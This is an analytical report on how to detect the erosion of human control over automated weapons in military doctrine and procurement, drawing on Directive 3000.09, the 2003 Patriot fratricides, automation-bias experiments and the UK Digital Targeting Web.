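# Observable signs that human control of weapons is eroding in military doctrine and procurement

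## What human control of weapons consists of, and what counts as a sign of its erosion

Human control of weapons is the part that people play in deciding when, where and against what a weapon uses force. That part is easy to identify with a rifle, but harder with a weapon whose sensors and software can pick out a target and attack it. Such weapons are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

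States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but not on what type or degree of control that requires. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, tries to answer that question.

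A government could give up human control of its weapons openly, by announcing that they may fire without human approval. Control can also shrink without an announcement, through changes in the mode in which a crew leaves a system, the number of drones one operator supervises, the seconds available to object, or the wording of a manual. To detect this early, an outsider has to understand what human control consists of and then know which facts to watch.

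### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a particular target. It has six steps: detect an object, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, fire, and stop. An operator can stop the attack at any point before launch and, with some munitions, while the weapon is in flight.

In a hypothetical example, the radar of an air-defence battery guarding an airfield detects six low, fast objects. Software compares their speed, height and course with stored profiles, labels them attack drones, ranks them by time to impact and assigns an interceptor to each. What happens next depends on whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, the three phrases used in most of the debate to describe human control.

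| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar | Radar | Radar |
| Identify | Software | Software | Software |
| Select | Software proposes | Software | Software |
| Approve | Operator, target by target | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fire | Launcher, once the operator approves | Launcher, unless the operator objects | Launcher |
| Stop | Operator | Operator, while time remains | Nobody |

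The battery does much the same work whether its operator is in, on or out of the loop. If the operator does nothing, the interceptors stay in their tubes when the operator is in the loop but launch when the operator is on the loop. An operator out of the loop can't affect the individual shot, because the last human decision came earlier, when an officer switched the battery on and set the sector and the kinds of target it may attack.

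Boulanin and colleagues argue that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that their surroundings trigger them, so the person who activates one does not know the specific target or the time and place of the strike. They propose three kinds of control. A force can restrict the weapon itself by limiting its target types, area and length of operation, and by including a way to switch it off. It can restrict the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. Or it can have people supervise the weapon and step in. Approving each engagement is a form of supervision, so a force can keep that approval and still lose control in other ways, such as by letting a weapon search a wider area for longer. A commander whose battery fires by itself at missiles over open sea for ten minutes may also have more control over events than an operator who approves whatever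 target appears on the screen.

Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee a correct decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion, so he authorised them to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or aiming a rifle, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. The air-defence battery is therefore a favourable case for automation. The same three columns would describe a gun on a city street, but the "identify" row would matter far more.

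Some of the steps can happen outside the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. If that is right, someone who examines only the drone or the launcher can miss where the choice occurs.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

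The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed public attempt to sort weapons by these steps. It reissued a 2012 policy and uses three categories.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition. A homing missile that needs no operator guidance after launch is semi-autonomous if crews use it in ways that make it likely to encounter only the targets they chose. An autonomous weapon is one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable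 levels of damage occur".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs semi-autonomous with "in the loop", supervised with "on the loop" and fully autonomous with "out of the loop". These pairings are adequate for most purposes but not exact. The directive lets an operator select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, without approving each aircraft separately. The table above defines "in the loop" as a person approving each individual engagement, so a weapon can be semi-autonomous without meeting that definition. It is also unclear what counts as a group, although the directive excludes a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against one formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives, and finds no clear answer to whether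 the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

For all three categories, the directive requires designers to build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This has never meant that a human must be in the loop, though people often read it that way. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already applied to guided munitions that "can independently select and discriminate targets", and it would have had little reason to cover them if it had ruled them out. The Congressional Research Service explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that human judgment means broad involvement in how, when, where and why a force employs a weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called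 "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon.

The directive requires senior review for most autonomous weapons. It exempts supervised weapons, such as the invented battery, that defend a staffed base against a saturation attack, meaning more incoming weapons than a crew can handle one at a time, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. An observer who assumes that the American baseline is a human in the loop will see such a battery with a human on the loop and wrongly report an erosion of human control.

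Officials have added to the confusion. A Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. Taken at face value, this describes current practice, but the directive does not require it, so the department could change the practice without amending the directive.

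The standard is also department policy, not statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. However, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

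### Creep, announced change and the shift

Autonomy creep is a loss of human control through small steps that no one presents as decisions to give it up. Suppose the crew of an air-defense battery at first approves every launch. After a hard exercise, the commander allows automatic fire against ballistic missiles because they arrive too fast for the crew to approve each launch. When cheap drones start arriving by the dozen, he extends the permission to them. The night shift finds it simpler to leave the automatic setting on. A staffing cut then puts one operator in charge of two batteries. Each step has a sensible reason and none needs a new policy, but by the end the operator only supervises launches that the crew used to approve.

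People can date an openly announced change and argue about it beforehand, whereas creep gives them no such occasion to object. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year from then on, so the 2023 wording may not be the last. Within a week, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to start operating by 1 October 2027 and that setting it up requires authorisation from Congress.

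A military can announce a command for unmanned weapons without disclosing whether its operators will approve each engagement. Some changes also fall between the two types. NDTV reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a revision of its targeting doctrine that describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The wording was deliberate, but nobody presented it to the public as a surrender of control, and it does not change crews' current orders. It seems best to count the revision as a possible step in creep and to leave open whether any change in firing practice will follow.

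This report calls that change in practice a shift, and defines it strictly so that a sign alone does not count as proof of one. A shift is a datable change after which a force engages targets without the individual human approval it used before. To date a shift, an observer has to establish which force and class of target it concerns, what approval the force used to require, and when the force first attacked such a target without that approval. The first attack is a better date than the order that permitted it, because a force can leave a permission unused for years.

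Under this definition, buying a weapon with an automatic mode, test-firing it or issuing a new manual does not count as a shift. The definition is strict enough that it also misses some losses of control. If an operator approves everything within a second, out of habit or misplaced trust in the software, no shift has taken place because the operator still approves, even though little control remains.

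Observers cannot tell from hardware alone whether human control has shifted. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security. The same drone can run either way, and a commander could order the switch. Combat records can be just as hard to interpret. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts inferred from attacks without a data link that the drone had acted on its own, but the manufacturer disputes this.

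### Six proposed signs, and how to judge them

A sign is an observable fact that someone proposes as evidence that human control is eroding or about to erode. Five candidates concern how forces operate weapons and write about them, and the sixth concerns the checks on new weapons:

- Crews or designers make an automatic mode, in which the system selects and engages whatever meets preset criteria, the normal setting instead of the exception.
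- Operators stop approving engagements and keep only a veto, so that silence comes to mean consent.
- The veto window shrinks, which is the time between the moment a person can first judge a proposed engagement and the last moment at which anyone can stop it.
- One operator controls or supervises more weapons or vehicles than before.
- Doctrine, policy or contracts change their wording, for example from "approve" to "monitor".
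- Review weakens, because the offices that test and question new weapons lose staff, time or authority.

A useful sign must be visible to someone outside the chain of command, appear early enough to leave time for a response, and be rarer where no shift follows. The second requirement is a problem for the move from approval to veto, because in live operations that move is the shift itself. The third is the easiest to forget. If nearly every army with drones assigns more of them to each operator, but only a few armies ever drop individual approval, an observer can see the increase early but learns very little from it.

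Staffing at the Pentagon shows how a sign can pass one test and leave the others open. A congressional watchdog found that the division that helps teach staff the department's guidelines on responsible AI received permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026 (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The figure is public and precise, but it doesn't show whether thin staffing of this kind tends to precede a change in who decides to fire.

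A sign is a false alarm if no shift in control follows it. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon removed the word "human" from before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the same directive defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. Observers can also miss a shift, when the force stops requiring human approval without any earlier sign. This could happen if an order moved the Altius from "in" to "on" the loop, because the change would need no purchase or new doctrine, and DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

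Without better evidence, an observer can miss fewer signs of erosion only by raising more false alarms. Treating every changed phrase as a warning will miss little but raise false alarms constantly, while waiting for a confirmed engagement without approval will seldom be wrong but always be too late. The right balance depends on what a warning leads to. Many false alarms are tolerable if a legislator only has to ask a question, but not if a government would respond to a rival's supposed shift by loosening control of its own weapons.

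## Automatic modes become the default, and operators veto instead of approving

Most weapons that can fire by themselves also have a setting in which they wait for a person's approval. The crew chooses the setting with a switch, a menu or a standing order. That choice determines whether the weapon fires when its operator is distracted, unsure or cut off from headquarters. Human-factors engineers call the approval setting "management by consent" and the automatic one "management by exception".

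An example with invented numbers shows how much the switch from approval to veto changes. Suppose an operator fails to decide in time on one track in five. When she does decide, she wrongly accepts the software's label on 30% of false tracks (such as a friendly aircraft labelled a missile) and wrongly rejects it on 5% of real missiles.

| | Approval | Automatic, with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| False track: chance of a wrong shot | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% |
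| Real missile: chance that nobody fires at it | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% |

Switching to automatic raises the rate of wrong shots by 20 percentage points and lowers the rate of missed missiles by the same amount, because the operator does nothing 20% of the time and the weapon now fires unless she vetoes. Her judgement is the same in both modes. Automatic mode is therefore a good choice where missiles are common and false tracks are rare, but a poor one where many friendly aircraft are flying.

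Approval gives less protection when the operator trusts the software too readily. If she comes to believe it on 95% of false tracks instead of 30%, the same calculation gives a wrong shot 76% of the time under the approval setting, even though nobody has changed the setting. An observer who watches only the mode would miss this loss of control.

### The settings on Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. US Navy training material describes two modes for air targets. In manual mode, the gun finds and tracks the target, assesses whether it is a threat and lights an indicator recommending fire, and a sailor then has to press a button to fire. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire once the target meets the firing criteria, and the sailor's job is to hold fire if something looks wrong.

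The automatic setting can fail even when no one at the console makes a bad decision. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, metallic strips that confuse radar, against an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, according to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium, the metal in the ammunition. A Phalanx burst is so short that an operator has to veto it before it starts, and the crew had no reason to expect that their own side's chaff would meet the gun's targeting criteria.

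Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, covers a large area with long-range missiles. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists four settings. In "semi-automatic", people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot. In "automatic special", they set priorities and the computer works out how to meet them. In "automatic", they see the data but the system runs without them, and in "casualty", it does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) focuses mainly on Aegis's "doctrine statements", rules that a crew writes in advance for tracks with a given speed, height or heading and activates as the situation changes. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at threats that match those rules without further human approval.

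The two accounts' labels do not match exactly. In Scharre's account, a ship can set Aegis to fire on sea-skimming missiles automatically while requiring a person to approve firing on anything else, so an observer would have to ask which targets the automatic mode covers. Requiring approval does not guarantee a good result either. The crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes made the decision themselves when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

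Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied it for the Army Research Laboratory, describes two main modes: semi-automatic, in which an operator has to act before the battery engages a target, and automatic, in which the battery engages unless an operator intervenes. Crews have generally used automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which arrive very fast and look like nothing else in the sky, and semi-automatic mode for aircraft.

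All three systems fit the pattern that Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, their survey of existing weapons for a Stockholm peace research institute. They reported that most weapons that can find and attack targets on their own are defensive and work under human supervision. Militaries intend these weapons to fire by themselves only when the engagement is too quick for people to respond. Patriot is the best-documented case of what can happen to that intention in a war.

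### Patriot in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery near the border tracked it descending, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

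The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, traced most of the causes to decisions others had made before that night. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in service around the world, but the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement let a crew treat anything the software identified as one of these missiles as a threat to itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats but had not taught them to spot false alarms.

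The board also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, provided that the system did not fire without the crew's approval.

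It is not entirely clear which setting the battery was in. The board describes a crew that decided and launched, which sounds like approval. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and in 2005 called its operating protocol "largely automatic". Both descriptions may be fair. A crew that has learned to fire in self-defence within a minute, relying on the software's label, still formally approves the launch but makes little of the decision itself.

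A second incident followed within two days. A US F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar. It belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt.

The third incident is the strongest evidence that a human step is not enough. According to Scharre, after the Tornado shootdown Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so that a person had to bring them to "ready" before they could fire. On 2 April a battery picked up what looked like a ballistic missile. The track was false, and interference between nearby Patriot radars may have caused it. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution, but the system was still set to fire automatically, so two missiles launched once the launchers were ready. They destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

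The remedy for the first death restored a human action to the sequence, but that action was not an approval. The officer meant "be prepared", but the order had the effect of giving the equipment permission to fire. The new procedure would have looked like tighter control on paper, and in one sense it was, but it also hid from the crew what would now happen if they stayed silent or, as in this case, acted cautiously.

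In reviewing the losses, the Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, where an automatic protocol makes sense, but in this war most of what flew near it was friendly. Very few of those flights could have produced a false track, but with so many flights and so few missiles, even a small error rate was a serious risk. The panel recommended a protocol that gave operators more oversight and control of major system actions. It also recommended repairing the identification equipment and improving how units shared the air picture.

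A senior air-defence general had asked the laboratory to explain an apparent lack of vigilance among Patriot operators and what the general called their absolute trust in automation. Hawley developed his answer over more than a decade and set it out in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that the Army had changed the operators' job without preparing anyone for the new one. Automation had turned operators into supervisors of a process they seldom had reason to interrupt. Supervising is harder than operating because supervisors must understand the system well enough to know when the software is wrong, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Yet the Army drilled crews in fixed routines and moved experienced soldiers to other posts. Hawley also reported that testers had seen misclassified tracks years before the war and that nobody had properly resolved the problem.

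Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated one. The Army improved the software and revised its procedures after 2003, but in 2017 he still doubted that training and career patterns had changed enough. If he is right, human control can erode even when the number of people at the console and the position of the switch stay the same.

### Roles that shrink through practice

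Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, examined whether the Patriot case was isolated or part of a wider pattern. Their study *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, draws on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems with automated features, compiled from open sources. It also examines the Vincennes disaster, the Patriot shootings, and the loss of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

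Bode and Watts argue that militaries settled what counts as acceptable human control long before diplomats discussed it. Over several decades, armed forces added automatic functions to air defence one at a time, each for a good operational reason. Operators moved from doing the work to supervising it, and this smaller role came to seem normal because everyone had it. Bode and Watts contend that real control over a particular shot requires an operator to understand how the system reaches its result, know enough about the situation outside, and have the time and ability to question what the screen shows. They find all three lacking in practice. A government can still cite these systems as proof that human control exists, and the low standard then carries over to the next generation of weapons.

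Bode and Watts give the fullest account of autonomy creep in one family of weapons, and the mechanism they describe is plausible. They show convincingly that a human operator's role can be almost entirely nominal, but their evidence that it usually is remains weaker. Their catalogue of features records what each system can do, not which settings crews normally use. The case studies are all disasters, so they don't show how often operators overruled a false track and nothing happened, which newspapers would not have reported. The cases also differ from one another. The Buk battery that destroyed the airliner over Ukraine is an older, more manual system, and its crew's lack of information about what was in the sky probably mattered more than any trust in automation.

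### What experiments find about approving and vetoing

An operator's approval may provide less control than it seems to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. In a classic 1999 test, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Half the students also had an automated aid, which they knew was imperfect. When the aid failed to mention a problem, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

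Those two errors match the two settings fairly well. An operator with a veto makes the first error by noticing nothing because the software has raised no doubt, and the weapon fires. An operator who approves a bad recommendation makes the second. People with an aid were worse than people without one at noticing what the aid had missed, which is a problem for any arrangement that relies on operators to catch exceptions.

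In a 2004 paper on decision aids under time pressure, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, discussed the retargeting of Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When a new target appears, the operator has to choose which missile in the air to send to it. Software can present the options for comparison or recommend one. Cummings warned that a single recommendation encourages people to stop looking for evidence against it. She argued against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly and the aid can't be perfectly reliable. Her conclusion conflicts with the usual military argument that time pressure calls for more automation.

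*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports the largest test of automation bias in a security setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how they described the adviser's reliability. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

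This is awkward for an army because a short familiarisation course might move recruits from suspicion to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no crew, commander or incoming missile. The result is some evidence of where automation bias begins, but weak evidence of how large it is among Patriot operators.

In another 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions with slightly higher stakes. Participants saw images briefly, had to tell enemies from civilians, and then decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, which sharply reduced their accuracy. Of these findings, this is the most troubling for approval as a safeguard, although the images were deliberately hard to judge and deferring to a second opinion can be reasonable when you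 are unsure of your own.

Institutions also affect how much operators trust automated weapons. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis and traced different habits of trust to how the Army and the Navy designed, trained for and commanded the two systems. Scholars disagree in a similar way about newer targeting software. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) reports that several blame the resulting harm on the user military's procedures and respect for the law, while others hold that the tools carry risks of their own. Patriot gives some support to the first view, and the experiments give some to the second, because the bias appears even in people who follow no military procedures.

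An observer would most want to know how often real crews overrule the system and how often they are right to do so. Laboratory results cannot show this, but a force could calculate it from its own logs. A falling override rate could mean either better software or crews checking less carefully, and only a test with planted false tracks would distinguish the two.

### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

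Britain is now considering how far the same arrangement should extend beyond air defence. The Digital Targeting Web is a Ministry of Defence programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides for the programme that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception", which is close to the wording of "management by exception".

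The slides are evidence of a design aim, not of how British forces fire weapons today. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reports that the government has promised a first usable version of the web in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Parliament's science and technology office, POST, describes the web as decision support for human operators and reports that the UK does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons. A fielded setting would be a configuration on equipment that a unit has taken on an operation, with orders on who may change it.

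"Targeting" is also a broader term than "firing". British doctrine, which Tollast and colleagues quote, defines it as the command process that "identifies, selects and prioritises targets". Targeting therefore includes sending a drone to look at the source of a radio signal and ranking a headquarters above a fuel dump. A force could automate all of that, require a person to approve every shot, and still describe its targeting as autonomous by default. The six words on the slide could mean this, or they could mean that firing is automated too.

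The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide for potential suppliers to the programme, lists "Assume automation; prove trust" as a guiding principle, with processes that run at machine speed. The software must identify targets automatically and present them to users. But the part on teaming people with AI states that "Humans need to remain in the loop", and in its example human operators check the software's output against the rules of engagement.

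Under that requirement, the humans are to remain in the loop "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Taken literally, this gives the decisions to the machine. The ministry almost certainly meant that the AI should do the augmenting, since the example beneath makes no sense otherwise. Still, a supplier is meant to build from this text, and it appears to be worded backwards on who makes the decisions, the point that matters most here.

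POST describes two hypothetical engagements. In the first, a ship detects drones heading for a British base, people at a headquarters confirm the threat, and they order a jet to shoot the drones down. In the second, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms it, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, but nobody approves the shot. This may be only an oversight in a short briefing, but a designer would have to decide at that step what the software does if the commander says nothing.

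Tollast and colleagues describe a similar case in which a drone investigates something that a satellite has spotted and instantly sends coordinates to an artillery unit. They conclude that no human would be involved in the kill chain, the sequence from detection to strike. This is true only if the guns also fire automatically when the coordinates arrive, because an artillery unit normally has people in it. But if the gunners routinely fire on whatever coordinates they receive, they are in much the same position as the Patriot crew with its label. Tollast and colleagues still expect people to keep many of these decisions, because signals can mislead and civilians may be close by.

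The pressure to make exceptions comes from the volume of targets. One European general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 a day. According to UK Defence Journal, which covered the August paper, the web's core team lists among its principles that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The think tank's researchers objected that safeguards add steps and so inherently slow a process. They also argued that in a large war, ministers and senior officials would have to leave most strike decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders. Such delegation differs from automation because a person still approves the strike, but that person has less time and less support for questioning what the screen shows.

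The ministry's public position allows either outcome. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the ministry says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person who can veto is involved, and the ministry judges whether that involvement is appropriate to the context. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from the summer that officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. If so, the slides are less of an outlier than the public position suggests. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 also envisages this arrangement, with AI initiating and humans monitoring.

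The slides are useful mainly because they give an early warning, but they are weak evidence of any particular outcome. Not everyone in British defence agrees that the web changes much. One senior policymaker told the researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. How the delivered software handles a proposed strike when the approver doesn't answer would be more telling. People are approving strikes if the proposal lapses, but they have only a veto if it goes ahead after a set number of seconds, even if the manual describes their role as approval.

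### Control that moves earlier

Defenders of automatic modes can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that limits people set in advance are also control, and that the people who set them often work under better conditions than a sailor who has a few seconds to respond to a flashing indicator. Boulanin and Verbruggen found such limits even in loitering munitions, which circle in search of a target and were the only offensive weapons they knew of that could find and attack one alone. People fix the time in the air, the area and the category of target beforehand. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes similar limits on automated air defence, which completes engagements without a person but only "within a narrow envelope", against parameters that a human has set.

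Some attacks may also leave no alternative to automatic mode. If a dozen missiles reach a ship together, a crew that insists on approving each shot may lose the ship and everyone aboard. The officer who switches to automatic in those circumstances has made the important decision, so it would be wrong to count that as a failure of human control.

Apart from the Jarrett incident, the reply works well for Phalanx on the open sea, because almost anything that flies at a warship very fast and very low is a missile. An officer on board also turns the setting on for a specific danger and can turn it off when the danger has passed.

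The argument that an earlier decision can replace approval works badly for Patriot in 2003. Control had moved earlier, to the people who wrote the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and the rules for firing at one, but they had not fitted them to Iraq. The crew had not written the criteria and could not properly check them. Nobody asked what besides a missile might match the criteria at that battery, in that airspace. An earlier decision can replace approval only if someone makes it for the specific place and time, and knows enough about both.

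The reply also weakens over time. A judgement that an area contains only enemy missiles may be correct for ten minutes but wrong by evening, when an airfield reopens. If the automatic mode stays on because no one has a reason to turn it off, the earlier decision gradually stops applying to the present situation.

Tollast and colleagues point out that, on land, Russian forces could broadcast false radio and radar signals, and that some real targets may be close to civilians or friendly troops. A decoy that would waste some of a human approver's attention can draw a munition when attack is the automatic default, and an opponent who learns the targeting criteria can choose where the munition lands. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that target-recognition software got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The software has improved a great deal since, but better recognition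 doesn't help much in determining who is inside a real vehicle.

War on the Rocks accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements must remain human, before they have fully integrated the software. That order seems right, because once a force has cut its staff and built its procedures around operators stepping in only for exceptions, it would have to restaff before it could return to requiring approval.

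The existence of an automatic mode is almost worthless as a sign of eroding control, because navies have had them for decades. A warship that sets Phalanx to automatic during a missile attack is not a warning sign either. The share of operating hours a system spends in automatic, and whether that share stays high after the threat has gone, are more informative, but normally only insiders have these figures. Outsiders can more easily learn what kinds of target the mode covers. If it spreads from ballistic missiles to drones, that may just be a sensible response to cheap drones. If it spreads to crewed aircraft, or to vehicles on a road, the decision to switch it on has to prevent far more mistakes than it could in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

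## Less time to veto

An operator whose weapon fires unless she objects needs time to notice that something is wrong. In air defence, her time to veto depends mainly on how fast the attacker flies and how far away the radar detects it. In a headquarters that approves strikes from a list, it depends on how many targets are on the list and how many people check them. An enemy can shorten an air-defence crew's time by buying faster missiles, while a headquarters largely sets its own workload.

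### How many seconds an air-defence crew has

Suppose a radar detects a missile at range Rd, and the battery has to destroy it before it comes closer than Rk. At speed v, the missile takes (Rd − Rk)/v to fly from one point to the other. The crew can't use all of that time. An interceptor with average speed u needs Rk/u to reach the meeting point, so it has to leave that much earlier. The system also needs some time, ts, to turn radar echoes into a labelled track that a person can judge. The veto window W is what remains:

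W = (Rd − Rk)/v − Rk/u − ts

Suppose a hypothetical battery detects missiles at 25 km, must intercept them at least 5 km away, fires an interceptor that flies at 1,000 m/s, and needs 10 seconds for processing. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 20 km in 67 seconds. Subtracting 5 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 10 for processing leaves the crew about 52 seconds to decide. A missile at 900 m/s covers the same distance in 22 seconds, which leaves about 7. Tripling the speed cuts the crew's time to about a seventh because the 15 seconds of flight and processing stay the same. At about 1,330 m/s, the crew has no time to decide. The time for decisions about nuclear launch is limited in the same way, but it is measured in minutes.

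Late detection can shorten the time to veto as much as a faster missile does. If a hill hides the slower missile until it is 12 km away, the crew has about 8 seconds, roughly what the faster missile left them. In the worst case, nobody detects the incoming weapon. On 1 March 2026, during a mass Iranian attack on American bases, a drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the defences stopped most of the attack but this drone went undetected. Automatic fire would not have helped, because the software had no target.

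The formula gives the longest window physics allows, and crews often have less. In automatic mode, an operator may have only the delay the designers built in before the weapon fires. Commanders also like to keep time for a second shot. If the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, it has to launch that interceptor earlier, and the window for the 300 m/s missile falls from 52 seconds to 39. The 900 m/s missile leaves no time for a second shot, even if the battery fires at the instant of detection. If the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight, it has a few more seconds to veto.

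When several attackers arrive together, an operator has even less time to judge each one. The table uses the same inputs, plus a propeller-driven drone at 50 m/s, and assumes that one operator judges the tracks one after another.

| Attackers arriving together | Seconds for each at 50 m/s | Seconds for each at 300 m/s | Seconds for each at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 52 | 7 |
| 3 | 128 | 17 | 2.4 |
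| 6 | 64 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 32 | 4 | 0.6 |

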